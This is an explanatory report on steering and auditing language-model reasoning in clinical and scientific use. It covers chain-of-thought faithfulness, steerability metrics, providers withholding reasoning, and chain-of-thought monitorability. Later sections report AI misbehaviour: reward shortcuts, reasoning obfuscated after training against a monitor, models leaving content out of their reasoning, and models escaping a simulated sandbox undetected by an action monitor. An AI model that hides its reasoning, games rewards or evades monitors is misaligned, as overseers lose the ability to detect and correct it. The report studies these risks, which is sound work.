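# Directing and Auditing the Reasoning of Language Models in Science and Medicine

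## What it means to direct and audit a model's reasoning

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a text will continue. Clinicians now consult these models about cases, and scientists use them to propose hypotheses, analyse data and run whole investigations. Directing a model's reasoning means influencing how it works through a problem, and auditing it means examining how the model reached an answer and whether anyone should rely on that answer. How far people can do either depends on how developers make these models and what they reward in training.

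### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for each token that could come next, selects one, appends it and starts again. Developers instil this ability during pre-training, when they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until it predicts well. The quantity that training drives down, as *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* sets it out, is

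$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Facts help to predict text, but so do the turns of phrase of a confident specialist, and the formula rewards both.

Next, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which people or a program score the outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to post-training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer.

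A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called the chain of thought, which the user may see in full, in summary or not at all. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they may reason before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, high up until it meets the grinder, and dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies this line by line (the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee). The reasoning model considers a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle before choosing the coffee bean.

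*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how such behaviour arises. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pre-trained model for correct final answers in the required format and placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and start again. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, which DeepSeek reduced with further training.

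A chain of thought is primarily text that helped the model reach rewarded answers during training. The reward did not depend on whether the written steps matched the computation that produced the answer. For every token, the model computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and the written steps affect the answer only by influencing later activations. Outsiders can examine activations only in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

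### Accuracy, transparency, steerability and faithfulness

Accuracy, transparency and steerability are three of four properties that people often conflate when they discuss these systems. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It concerns the reasoning outcome, which *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) distinguishes from reasoning behaviour, the flow of logic that leads to the outcome. That review of medical models found remarkably few studies of reasoning behaviour. Transparency is how much of the model's work a user can see. Steerability is how reliably a user can get the model to reason or answer as intended. It needs a separate term because a user may see all of the model's work and still have no influence over it.

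Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. A reader can judge from the text how plausible, or convincing, the reasons are, but not how faithful they are, and even very plausible reasons can be completely unfaithful.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme clinical case, in which Stanford researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a public chest X-ray benchmark with every image removed. On held-out questions, the model outscored all the leading image-reading models it was compared with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It scored well because the wording and structure of the questions gave answers away, which is a fault in the test. The model also wrote explanations about X-rays it had never received, so the reasons it stated cannot have been the real ones, even though some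 of the explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Commercial models do something similar by accident. When the researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about images that had been left out, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical licensing questions and asked for each answer and the clinical concepts behind it. In an ablation test, they then deleted one cited concept from the question and asked again to see whether the answer changed. One question describes a newborn girl with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect for an answer based on a diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic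 disorder. Its answer changed when the heart defect was deleted but not when the facial features were.

Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts made that kind of difference. The figure probably overstates the problem, since a diagnosis supported by several independent pieces of evidence should survive the loss of one. That would also help explain why deletions affected right answers less than wrong ones. Still, a doctor reading the list for the newborn could not have told which items mattered.

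Reasoning that looks good can still lead to a wrong answer. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the reasoning scored above the threshold for high quality in 91% of evaluations, while mean accuracy was 56.3%. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' explanations of one medical exam question. The explanations match in length, form and confidence but differ on one anatomical fact, which determines the answer. Conversely, when models moved from a static task to an interactive one in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), their grasp of the supporting evidence declined more than their accuracy, so some correct diagnoses came without all the evidence that should have supported them.

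A model can lack steerability even when its whole chain of thought is visible. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words and asked for the sum of 10 and 5. The model began its chain of thought by restating the word limit, then exceeded it and gave the right total. Across six open-weight models and 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, 15.6% of the chains of thought followed such instructions, compared with 57.3% of final answers when the same instructions applied to the answers. The instructions concerned form (language, length, capital letters, commas), so the experiment does not show how models respond to instructions about substance, such as "rule out a drug interaction first". But the failures on form give some reason to doubt that models would follow those instructions either.

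DENDRAL, a chemistry program from 1965, worked out molecular structures from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not match, and a chemist could inspect every step. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, across eight scientific domains. The best agents scored close to full marks on routine simulations, and the researchers could read everything the agents wrote and did. But in 68% of the records an agent gathered a result and then did not use it, and only 26% showed an agent revising a belief after a test had refuted it. A reader who assumed that an agent had based its conclusion on the evidence in its record would therefore often have been wrong.

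That finding has two limits. First, the rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mostly required following a procedure, where it may do the least harm. The rate was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Second, the models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and stronger models now exist. However, the stronger models among the three retrieved more knowledge and executed procedures better, but the coherence of their reasoning differed little.

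### Diagnosis and discovery

Someone who asks a model for a recipe or a short program can usually judge the result within minutes. Clinicians and scientists often cannot, but they know things that the model does not. A clinician has examined the patient and noticed things that never reached the notes. A scientist remembers what did not work. The published record largely omits failed experiments, discarded alternatives and changes of mind, as *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) points out, so models have had little chance to learn from them.

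People may also learn the truth late or never. A patient can recover while being treated for the wrong disease, and a hypothesis can go untested for years because the experiment costs too much. Someone still has to defend the decision to a family, a reviewer, or a court.

The two fields differ in other respects. A diagnosing clinician sees many patients, has little time for each, and decides about an identifiable person. With so many patients, a hospital can count a model's errors over thousands of cases, but it cannot tell from those counts whether the model is wrong about this patient. Haste also encourages overreliance, or automation bias, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret an electrocardiogram that did not exist, as could happen if an upload failed. The common diagnoses included a heart attack needing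 immediate treatment, and nothing in the wording would have warned a busy reader that the electrocardiogram was missing.

Clinicians also want a model's reasoning to do more than justify its answer. It can add to the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of reasoning steps in most leading models agree with established medical knowledge, while scores for completeness generally lie between 70% and 80%. Omissions are the more serious problem here because they are harder for a doctor to notice than a false statement on the page.

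Discovery offers few cases, each run is long, and there are no known answers to check the model against. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a battery compound in which an AI agent took the lead in proposing molecules and chemists made and measured them. The search covered 17 candidates in three rounds. The leading candidate improved on the published baseline by 130 millivolts, but it turned out to have poor electrochemical reversibility, which no property predictor had flagged. The agent proposed competing explanations and tests to distinguish them, traced the problem to a reaction with potassium ions, and suggested a replacement that kept 90 of the 130 millivolts.

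Seventeen molecules are far too few to give a reliable error rate. Until the laboratory result arrives, the chemists can rely only on the agent's reasoning and their own knowledge. They have more time than clinicians do, but also more material to review. A research project that runs for months can produce tens of thousands of lines of machine-written code, and nobody will read all of it before choosing the next experiment.

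### The complaint that experts lack control

In August 2025, three Microsoft employees argued that scientists need to be able to correct a model's reasoning (Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell, 2025, *Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization*). The provider instils a model's reasoning habits during post-training, and the model stops learning when the provider hands it over. After that, users can influence it only through the text of the conversation. Retraining would require good data, which often does not exist at the edge of a field. Yet scientists have to be able to explain how a result came about and argue for or against each step. Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell conclude that reasoning nobody can correct can lead to "indefensibility in the scientific context", and they compare accepting it to accepting research that fails peer review. Microsoft's *Self-adaptive reasoning for science*, written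 for a general audience, says that the developer has "pre-baked" the behaviour and that the model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

The company had a commercial interest in the complaint, which it published together with a system that lets scientists edit a model's reasoning. Even so, the factual premise is reasonably well supported. Kwon and colleagues measured low compliance, and *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following instructions.

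The step from "cannot correct" to "cannot defend" is weaker. Scientists defend measurements from instruments whose workings they could never alter, because they have calibrated them. Correction also helps only if the written steps affect the answer. If they don't, fixing a step changes the text but not the conclusion, so the demand for control depends on faithfulness more than its proponents acknowledge.

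Controlling a model's reasoning may also reduce its performance. Guo and colleagues did not constrain their model's reasoning because they suspected that human patterns would hold it back. When they first trained it on examples of conversational, human-style thinking, its score on the mathematics contest fell from 77.9% to 59.0%. They attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and the finished model recovered to 79.8%.

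By November 2026, the complaint had shifted from single steps to whole projects. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) write in *DiscoveryAgent* that scientists have to choose between supervising every analysis and passively reviewing a mass of research they had little part in. They want experts to choose and replace hypotheses between rounds of work while agents carry out the analyses. They also want a record that scientists can question, with every claim traceable to the analysis behind it. This kind of steering is more modest than editing a chain of thought, and probably more attainable.

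Well-tested answers may be enough, however, where a decisive test exists and its result arrives before anyone has to act. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls nature honest, and an experiment comes out the same way however the hypothesis arose. The battery chemists, for example, found the flaw in their compound by measuring it. A patient in an emergency department cannot count on having such a test, or on getting its result in time.

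The expert first finds out what the provider lets users see and change. They then instruct the model, bring in their own judgement at the right moment, and correct the reasoning as it runs. In open-weight models, this correction can extend to the activations. Next, they test the model's stated reasons and check the answer without relying on them. After human review, the expert records what they decided and why.

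## What users can see and change, and what providers keep

A person can direct or audit a model at six points: the prompt, the reasoning effort, the text of the chain of thought, the activations, the training, and the selection among several outputs. Each requires a different kind of access. Hospitals and laboratories often get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a provider's model.

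| Point of intervention | What a person can change there | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, the case details, the instructions | A chat window or an API | Every user, though the maker of a clinical product may write part of the prompt out of the user's sight |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model may reason | A setting in the API or the application | Whoever builds the software, and sometimes its users |
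| Chain of thought | The written steps | The full text, and a way to restart the model from an altered version | The provider, and people who run open-weight models |
| Activations | The internal numbers, as the model computes them | The parameters, and software that can intervene in them | The provider, and researchers with open-weight models |
| Training | The model's habits | The parameters, hardware and good examples | The provider, and well-equipped groups with open-weight models |
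| Selection among outputs | Which of several answers to keep | Permission to ask more than once | Every user who can pay for the repeats |

Most clinicians and scientists therefore control the prompt and the selection, and perhaps the effort. Effort settings are coarse. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", although GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 4 Argon. A higher level produces more reasoning but does not direct it, and OpenAI advises developers not to treat effort as the main remedy for poor answers. Google Cloud warns that even with reasoning switched on, a model may answer some requests without it, which leaves an auditor no reasoning to examine.

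Anyone can ask the same question several times and choose among the answers, but here too users have lost some control. They could once set the temperature, which determines how random the choice of each token is. Answers were nearly the same every time at a low temperature and varied more as it rose. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its newest models accept only the default temperature, and under the October 2026 version of the API, every Claude model rejects a request that sets one.

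### What the three large providers show

None of the three providers gives ordinary API users the full chain of thought of its leading models. All three offer a summary, but only on request. The entry for Google is based on its *Gemini thinking*.

| Provider | Shown by default | Shown on request | Can users edit the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (newest Claude models) | Nothing | A summary | No |
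| OpenAI (current reasoning models) | Nothing | A summary; for the latest models OpenAI may first verify the organisation | No |
| Google (Gemini models) | Nothing | A summary | No |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

Users can't edit the reasoning because the provider encrypts it. The user's software receives the encrypted copy and sends it back with the next message so the model can continue where it stopped. Anthropic's API requires developers to return the latest reasoning blocks unchanged, and Google tells developers to do the same. Users also can't prefill an answer, which means writing its opening for the model to continue, with Claude 4.6 and later models.

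Providers have also begun to restrict edits to the conversation around the reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message can cause the API to reject the request. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI discards any reasoning that follows an edited passage. These restrictions limit what an outsider can learn from an ablation test. A doctor can delete a symptom, start a new conversation and compare the two answers, but cannot hold the original reasoning fixed while changing one detail in the messages before it.

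The summaries also need careful reading. At Anthropic, a different model writes them. Google Cloud gives a sample for the equation $x^2 + 4x + 4 = 0$ in which the model appears to think in the first person, with "My gut tells me to try factoring". The sample reads like a raw transcript, and Google Cloud confusingly says it provides "the full thinking process" in one place but describes summarised steps in another. Someone who finds such a passage in a patient's file could easily mistake it for the original reasoning.

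Users cannot get around this by asking the model to print its reasoning in the answer. Several Claude models may refuse such a request, and Anthropic labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". A clinician can still ask the model to justify its answer, but the model writes a new justification, which may differ from its earlier reasoning.

### Open-weight models

Anyone running an open-weight model can read its whole chain of thought, cut it off, rewrite a step and let the model continue. They can also alter the model's activations or retrain it. OpenAI publishes a family of open-weight models, gpt-oss, with the raw chain of thought available.

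That access goes to the person running the model, who is seldom the person treating the patient. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. So a doctor using a product built on an open-weight model may see as little of the reasoning as a doctor using Claude or GPT. A hospital buying such a product should ask the vendor who can read the reasoning and how long the vendor keeps it.

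### Why providers withhold the text, and what an auditor loses

Anthropic's stated reason is "preventing misuse". OpenAI wrote in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries "for safety". It also discards reasoning when a user changes model family or organisation, which its current documentation describes as a safeguard against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A full chain of thought would be valuable training material for a competitor, so there is a clear commercial motive for withholding it.

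There is also an argument for secrecy unrelated to competitors. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered whether developers should let users read a model's reasoning and report problems. They feared that this would backfire. The developer would risk embarrassment and lawsuits over what the reasoning contains, and would want to train the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Readers would then learn less from it. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation either way.

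The argument justifies some secrecy, but less than the providers practise. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality creates much less of that pressure than a large number of users who can share screenshots. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls for giving such auditors access and for publishing four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems in it, and how much the text helps them do so. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

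In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna searched the session records on his own computer for a coding agent's reasoning. He found a 600-character signature but no text. The signature contains the encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic has the key. A laboratory in the same position can prove that the model reasoned before it recommended an experiment, but cannot read the reasoning.

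A summary partly makes up for not seeing the full reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which is enough for many purposes, but the model that writes the summary has to choose which ideas are key. Suppose a model considers a blood clot in the lung, dismisses it because it misreads a test result, and moves on to pneumonia. A summary that mentions only pneumonia may describe the argument fairly but omit the error that a doctor needed to see. The reader cannot tell whether a missing step was left out of the summary or never taken.

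### Why readable reasoning may become rarer

The concern now extends to the text that providers keep for themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought has been unusually good evidence, but the reasons for this may not last.

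Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave two of those reasons. One comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. It can return to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A model with $L$ layers can therefore carry out at most about $L$ steps in sequence without using its own text, but writing $n$ tokens raises that limit to about $nL$. On hard problems, the model has to use its text as working memory. People can usually read that text because the model learned to write from human language.

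The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This habit is weaker evidence because training can change it. Korbak and colleagues also point out that even on hard problems, models may not write out all of the relevant reasoning.

A model's written reasoning could become less readable in several ways. Heavier reinforcement learning on final answers does not reward a model for reasoning in ordinary English, and DeepSeek-R1's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild example of the result. Developers may also reward or penalise the reasoning text directly. Even if they score only the answers, training can still change the reasoning text, because the same parameters produce both. Finally, new designs may let models reason at length in their activations without writing anything down.

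OpenAI's researchers have tried to measure the property. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they gave a second model, GPT-5 Thinking, the task of spotting particular behaviour in a first model's chain of thought. They scored it by

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and correctly clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, which favours higher effort settings for work that someone will later have to audit, provided the auditor can see the text.

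*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. This can be true even if hard problems require a model to write out its reasoning, because the model may write at length about a problem that is beyond it without revealing how it settled on an answer. The reasoning may therefore be least informative in the cases where a specialist most wants to consult a model.

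In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might erode. By December, AISI had test results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. AISI measured each problem's difficulty by how long it would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. Much of the reasoning that models once had to write out no longer needs to be written. AISI tested only mathematics, but many diagnostic questions take an experienced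 physician far less than 40 minutes, so a model may not need written reasoning to answer them.

Another AISI experiment gives some idea of how well oversight works without the reasoning text. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, 64% of the total, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Doctors are looking for mistakes rather than escapes, but a user who receives only the answer has even less information than that monitor had.

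### Penalising the written reasoning

A developer can damage this evidence while trying to improve the model. Suppose training penalises shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. If the penalty also applies to the model's chain of thought, the model can avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and training rewards both equally.

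*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* recounts OpenAI's 2025 finding that when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, bad behaviour can persist in a form the monitor no longer detects. The model would then seem to be becoming more honest to an auditor who relied on the chain of thought, even though some of its misconduct was only hidden.

The harm is not inevitable. In another case, OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning text during training, investigated, and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research found that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. The damage from such training probably depends on how strong the penalty is and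 on whether the model can still earn its reward while writing openly.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can have a similar effect. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. And because the answer depends on the text before it, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper also offers two mitigations.

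Some developers may choose to supervise a model's reasoning even if doing so makes the reasoning text less revealing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that this could make models safer and might turn out to be the right course. The trade-off could be worthwhile for a hospital if the answers improved, but the hospital would need other evidence of the improvement because it could no longer rely on the reasoning text.

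### Shaping the text and trusting it

Users who direct a model's reasoning face a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a model took drug interactions into account. Let $S$ mean that an interaction check appears in the text, and $U$ that the model used such a check in reaching its answer. Seeing the check multiplies the odds that the model used it by

$$\frac{P(S \mid U)}{P(S \mid \text{not } U)}$$

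In an invented example, a model writes out the check, without being told to, in 80% of the cases where it uses the check and 20% of the cases where it does not. The factor is 4, which is useful evidence. If the pharmacist then instructs the model always to write out the check, and the two figures become 95% and 90%, the factor falls to about 1.06. Any instruction that the model follows regardless of what it is computing will push the factor towards one.

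The instruction may still be worth giving, because writing out the check may cause the model to use it. But a pharmacist who asks for the check can't treat its appearance as a sign that the model found drug interactions relevant.

The low compliance that Kwon and colleagues measured is a nuisance for anyone trying to steer a model's reasoning, but it may help those auditing it. OpenAI found a similar weakness when it studied how well models control their chains of thought, and called it good news because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning.

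AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. If the trend continues, scientists and doctors will get the steerable models they have asked for, but the chain of thought will be weaker evidence.

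Users can protect some of the value of the written reasoning. If they ask for something that can be checked, such as "calculate the creatinine clearance and show the figures", a pharmacist can redo the calculation instead of trusting the text. It also helps to run the case once without instructions about reasoning and keep that output for comparison. Choosing among several outputs by how good their reasoning looks is riskier, because it favours plausible text in the same way that a penalty on the written reasoning does.

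A more hopeful reply is that developers can train for readability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, begin with the mutual information between the chain of thought $C$ and the output $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\log \frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

A monitor cannot succeed if the reasoning text carries no information about the model's output. Even when the text does carry information, the monitor may fail to extract it or may judge it badly. One training method therefore rewards the model for reasoning that carries more information about its output, without anyone having to label good and bad examples. In several environments, this method kept the text from becoming misleading even when the model was also trained against a monitor, and it restored monitorability that earlier training had damaged.

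The result is evidence that training can reward reasoning text without spoiling it. It is less useful to a doctor than to a developer watching for misconduct, because a chain of thought that said only "the answer is pneumonia" would carry a great deal of information about the output and none about why the model chose it. Only someone who can train the model can apply the method, so users of Claude, GPT or Gemini depend on the provider to do so.

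## Directing the reasoning with written instructions

Kwon and colleagues measured low compliance with instructions about the form of a model's reasoning, but users usually care more about its substance, such as whether the model considers a rare disease or plans a synthesis in a certain order. A model may do only part of what they ask and also change something they wanted to keep, so counting instructions as obeyed or disobeyed misses much of their effect.

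### Measuring the response to a request

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a request as a movement through a space of goals. Each axis of the space is a property that a program can score, such as reading difficulty or formality. The original text lies at the point $z_0$, the text the user wants at $z^*$, and the text the model writes at $\hat{z}$. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

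$$\text{steering error} = \|z^* - \hat{z}\|_2$$

Suppose a doctor wants a letter to a patient to be three units simpler and just as formal. The requested movement is (3, 0). The model's version moves by (2, 1), which makes the letter two units simpler and one unit less formal. It falls short by 1 in the requested direction and has a side effect of 1 at right angles to it. The total error is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$.

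A letter that became 1.59 units simpler and no chattier would have the same total error. The doctor could fix that one by asking for more of the same, whereas the chatty letter needs a different kind of repair. Chang and colleagues therefore report the two parts separately, each as a proportion:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{sproj}_{z^*-z_0}(z^*-\hat{z})}{\|z^*-z_0\|_2} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{sproj}^{\perp}_{z^*-z_0}(z^*-\hat{z})}{\|\hat{z}-z_0\|_2}$$

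sproj is the length of the part of the error along the requested direction, and sproj$^{\perp}$ is the length of the part at right angles to it. Miscalibration is sproj divided by the length of the requested movement, and orthogonality is sproj$^{\perp}$ divided by the length of the actual movement. For the doctor's letter, they are $1/3 \approx 0.33$ and $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements, which is about 27 degrees for the letter.

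Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, and passages about novels and television. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each from 0 to 1. The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals. They spread the goals evenly, so that an unusual request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, or about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Larger and newer models generally came closer to the requested size of change, but their side effects hardly shrank. When users asked for text that was harder to read and did not mention formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal as well. Its error was 0.535 for requests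 that opposed this tendency, such as "harder to read and less formal", and 0.404 for requests that moved difficulty and formality together.

Better prompts helped only with the size of the change. More specific instructions, without a warning to leave everything else alone, cut Llama-3.1-8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed large under every wording, even those that included the warning.

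Asking the same small model four times and keeping the best answer worked better, lowering its error to 0.404, below that of any model the researchers tested with a single answer. Each further doubling of the number of answers lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The researchers could pick the best answer only because a program measured each one against the goal, and doctors have no such program for a differential diagnosis.

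They also fine-tuned the small model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This test was easier, with two axes (reading difficulty and formality) and a requested change on only one. The figures are means, and lower is better.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 answers, before fine-tuning | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
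| After fine-tuning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Fine-tuning largely corrected the shortfall, but the side effects became slightly worse. The original model's figure for side effects makes it look better than it was, because it returned the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects. The fine-tuned model never returned the text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning separated the two properties. Requests to move the properties in opposite directions originally had more side effects than requests to move them together, but fine-tuning shrank the difference from 0.114 to 0.005. This was mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests to move the properties together. For requests to move them in opposite directions, side effects fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

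These experiments measured prose style in models no newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so their numbers should not be applied to a current model reasoning about a patient. It is still useful to check an instruction's side effects as well as its intended effect. A doctor who asks a model to pay more attention to rare diseases can check whether its list of possible diagnoses now includes them and whether a common disease has dropped off.

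### What a model can produce and what a user can get

The best-of-four result implies that good answers were within the model's range but seldom came up. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, built a theory and a set of user experiments around that difference. Let $r$ score how well an output serves a user's purpose. Let $r^*_X$ be the best score that any output could have, $r^*_S$ the best score among the outputs the model is able to produce, and $r_h$ the score of what the user ends up with. Then

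$$r^*_X - r_h = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r_h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

A better model may close the first gap without narrowing the second. A model can also close the second gap but not the first. For example, a model that can give only one answer is perfectly steerable but nearly useless.

The second gap is hard to measure because a disappointed user may have wanted something the model could not produce. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to make a model reproduce one of its own outputs, so the target was certainly achievable.

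In the main study, 277 people tried to recreate 554 pictures with ten image generators, with five attempts at each picture. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models often didn't follow descriptions that were good enough. In 54% of cases, the judges thought that a user's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model had made from it.

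Some of the improvement over five attempts was luck. As a comparison, a language model reworded each user's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of attempts, this blind rewording achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87%. People who get a better result after refining a prompt are therefore likely to overestimate how much they have learned about talking to the model.

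In a smaller study of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, participants saw a news headline and a rewritten version, and tried to get the model to produce that version. The judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was not reliably closer to the target than the first. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the target, which made the task harder than ordinary editing. But someone who asks a model for a diagnosis is under a similar restriction, because they don't yet know the words of the answer.

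In another experiment, with an older image generator, users chose among variations the system offered instead of describing what they wanted. After the researchers trained the system to offer useful variations, the average improvement was more than twice what users achieved by rewriting prompts.

### Telling a model which kind of reasoning to use

Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning, which neither set of experiments above did. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, they told models to use a kind of reasoning that did not suit the problem.

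They used three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a general rule to a case and reaches a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if everyone on a drug needs a monthly blood test and this patient takes the drug, then this patient needs the test. Induction infers a general rule from observations, as when several patients on the drug develop a rash and a doctor concludes that the drug causes rashes. Abduction, which makes up much of diagnosis, is the search for the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. For example, if a patient has a rash and started the drug last week, the drug is probably responsible.

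The researchers gave eight models logic puzzles, number sequences, stories with a missing middle, and factual claims to verify. Each prompt described one of the three kinds of reasoning and told the model to use it. Another model then classified the reasoning.

| What the model's reasoning did | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Suited the problem but disobeyed the instruction | 43.5% |
| Obeyed the instruction but did not suit the problem | 18.6% |
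| Neither | 5.7% |
| Both (the remainder) | about 32% |

The last row can only contain cases in which the instruction suited the problem. Each problem appeared with each of the three instructions, so the instruction was unsuitable in about two-thirds of the responses. Dividing 18.6% by two-thirds gives about 28%, which is roughly how often models followed an unsuitable instruction.

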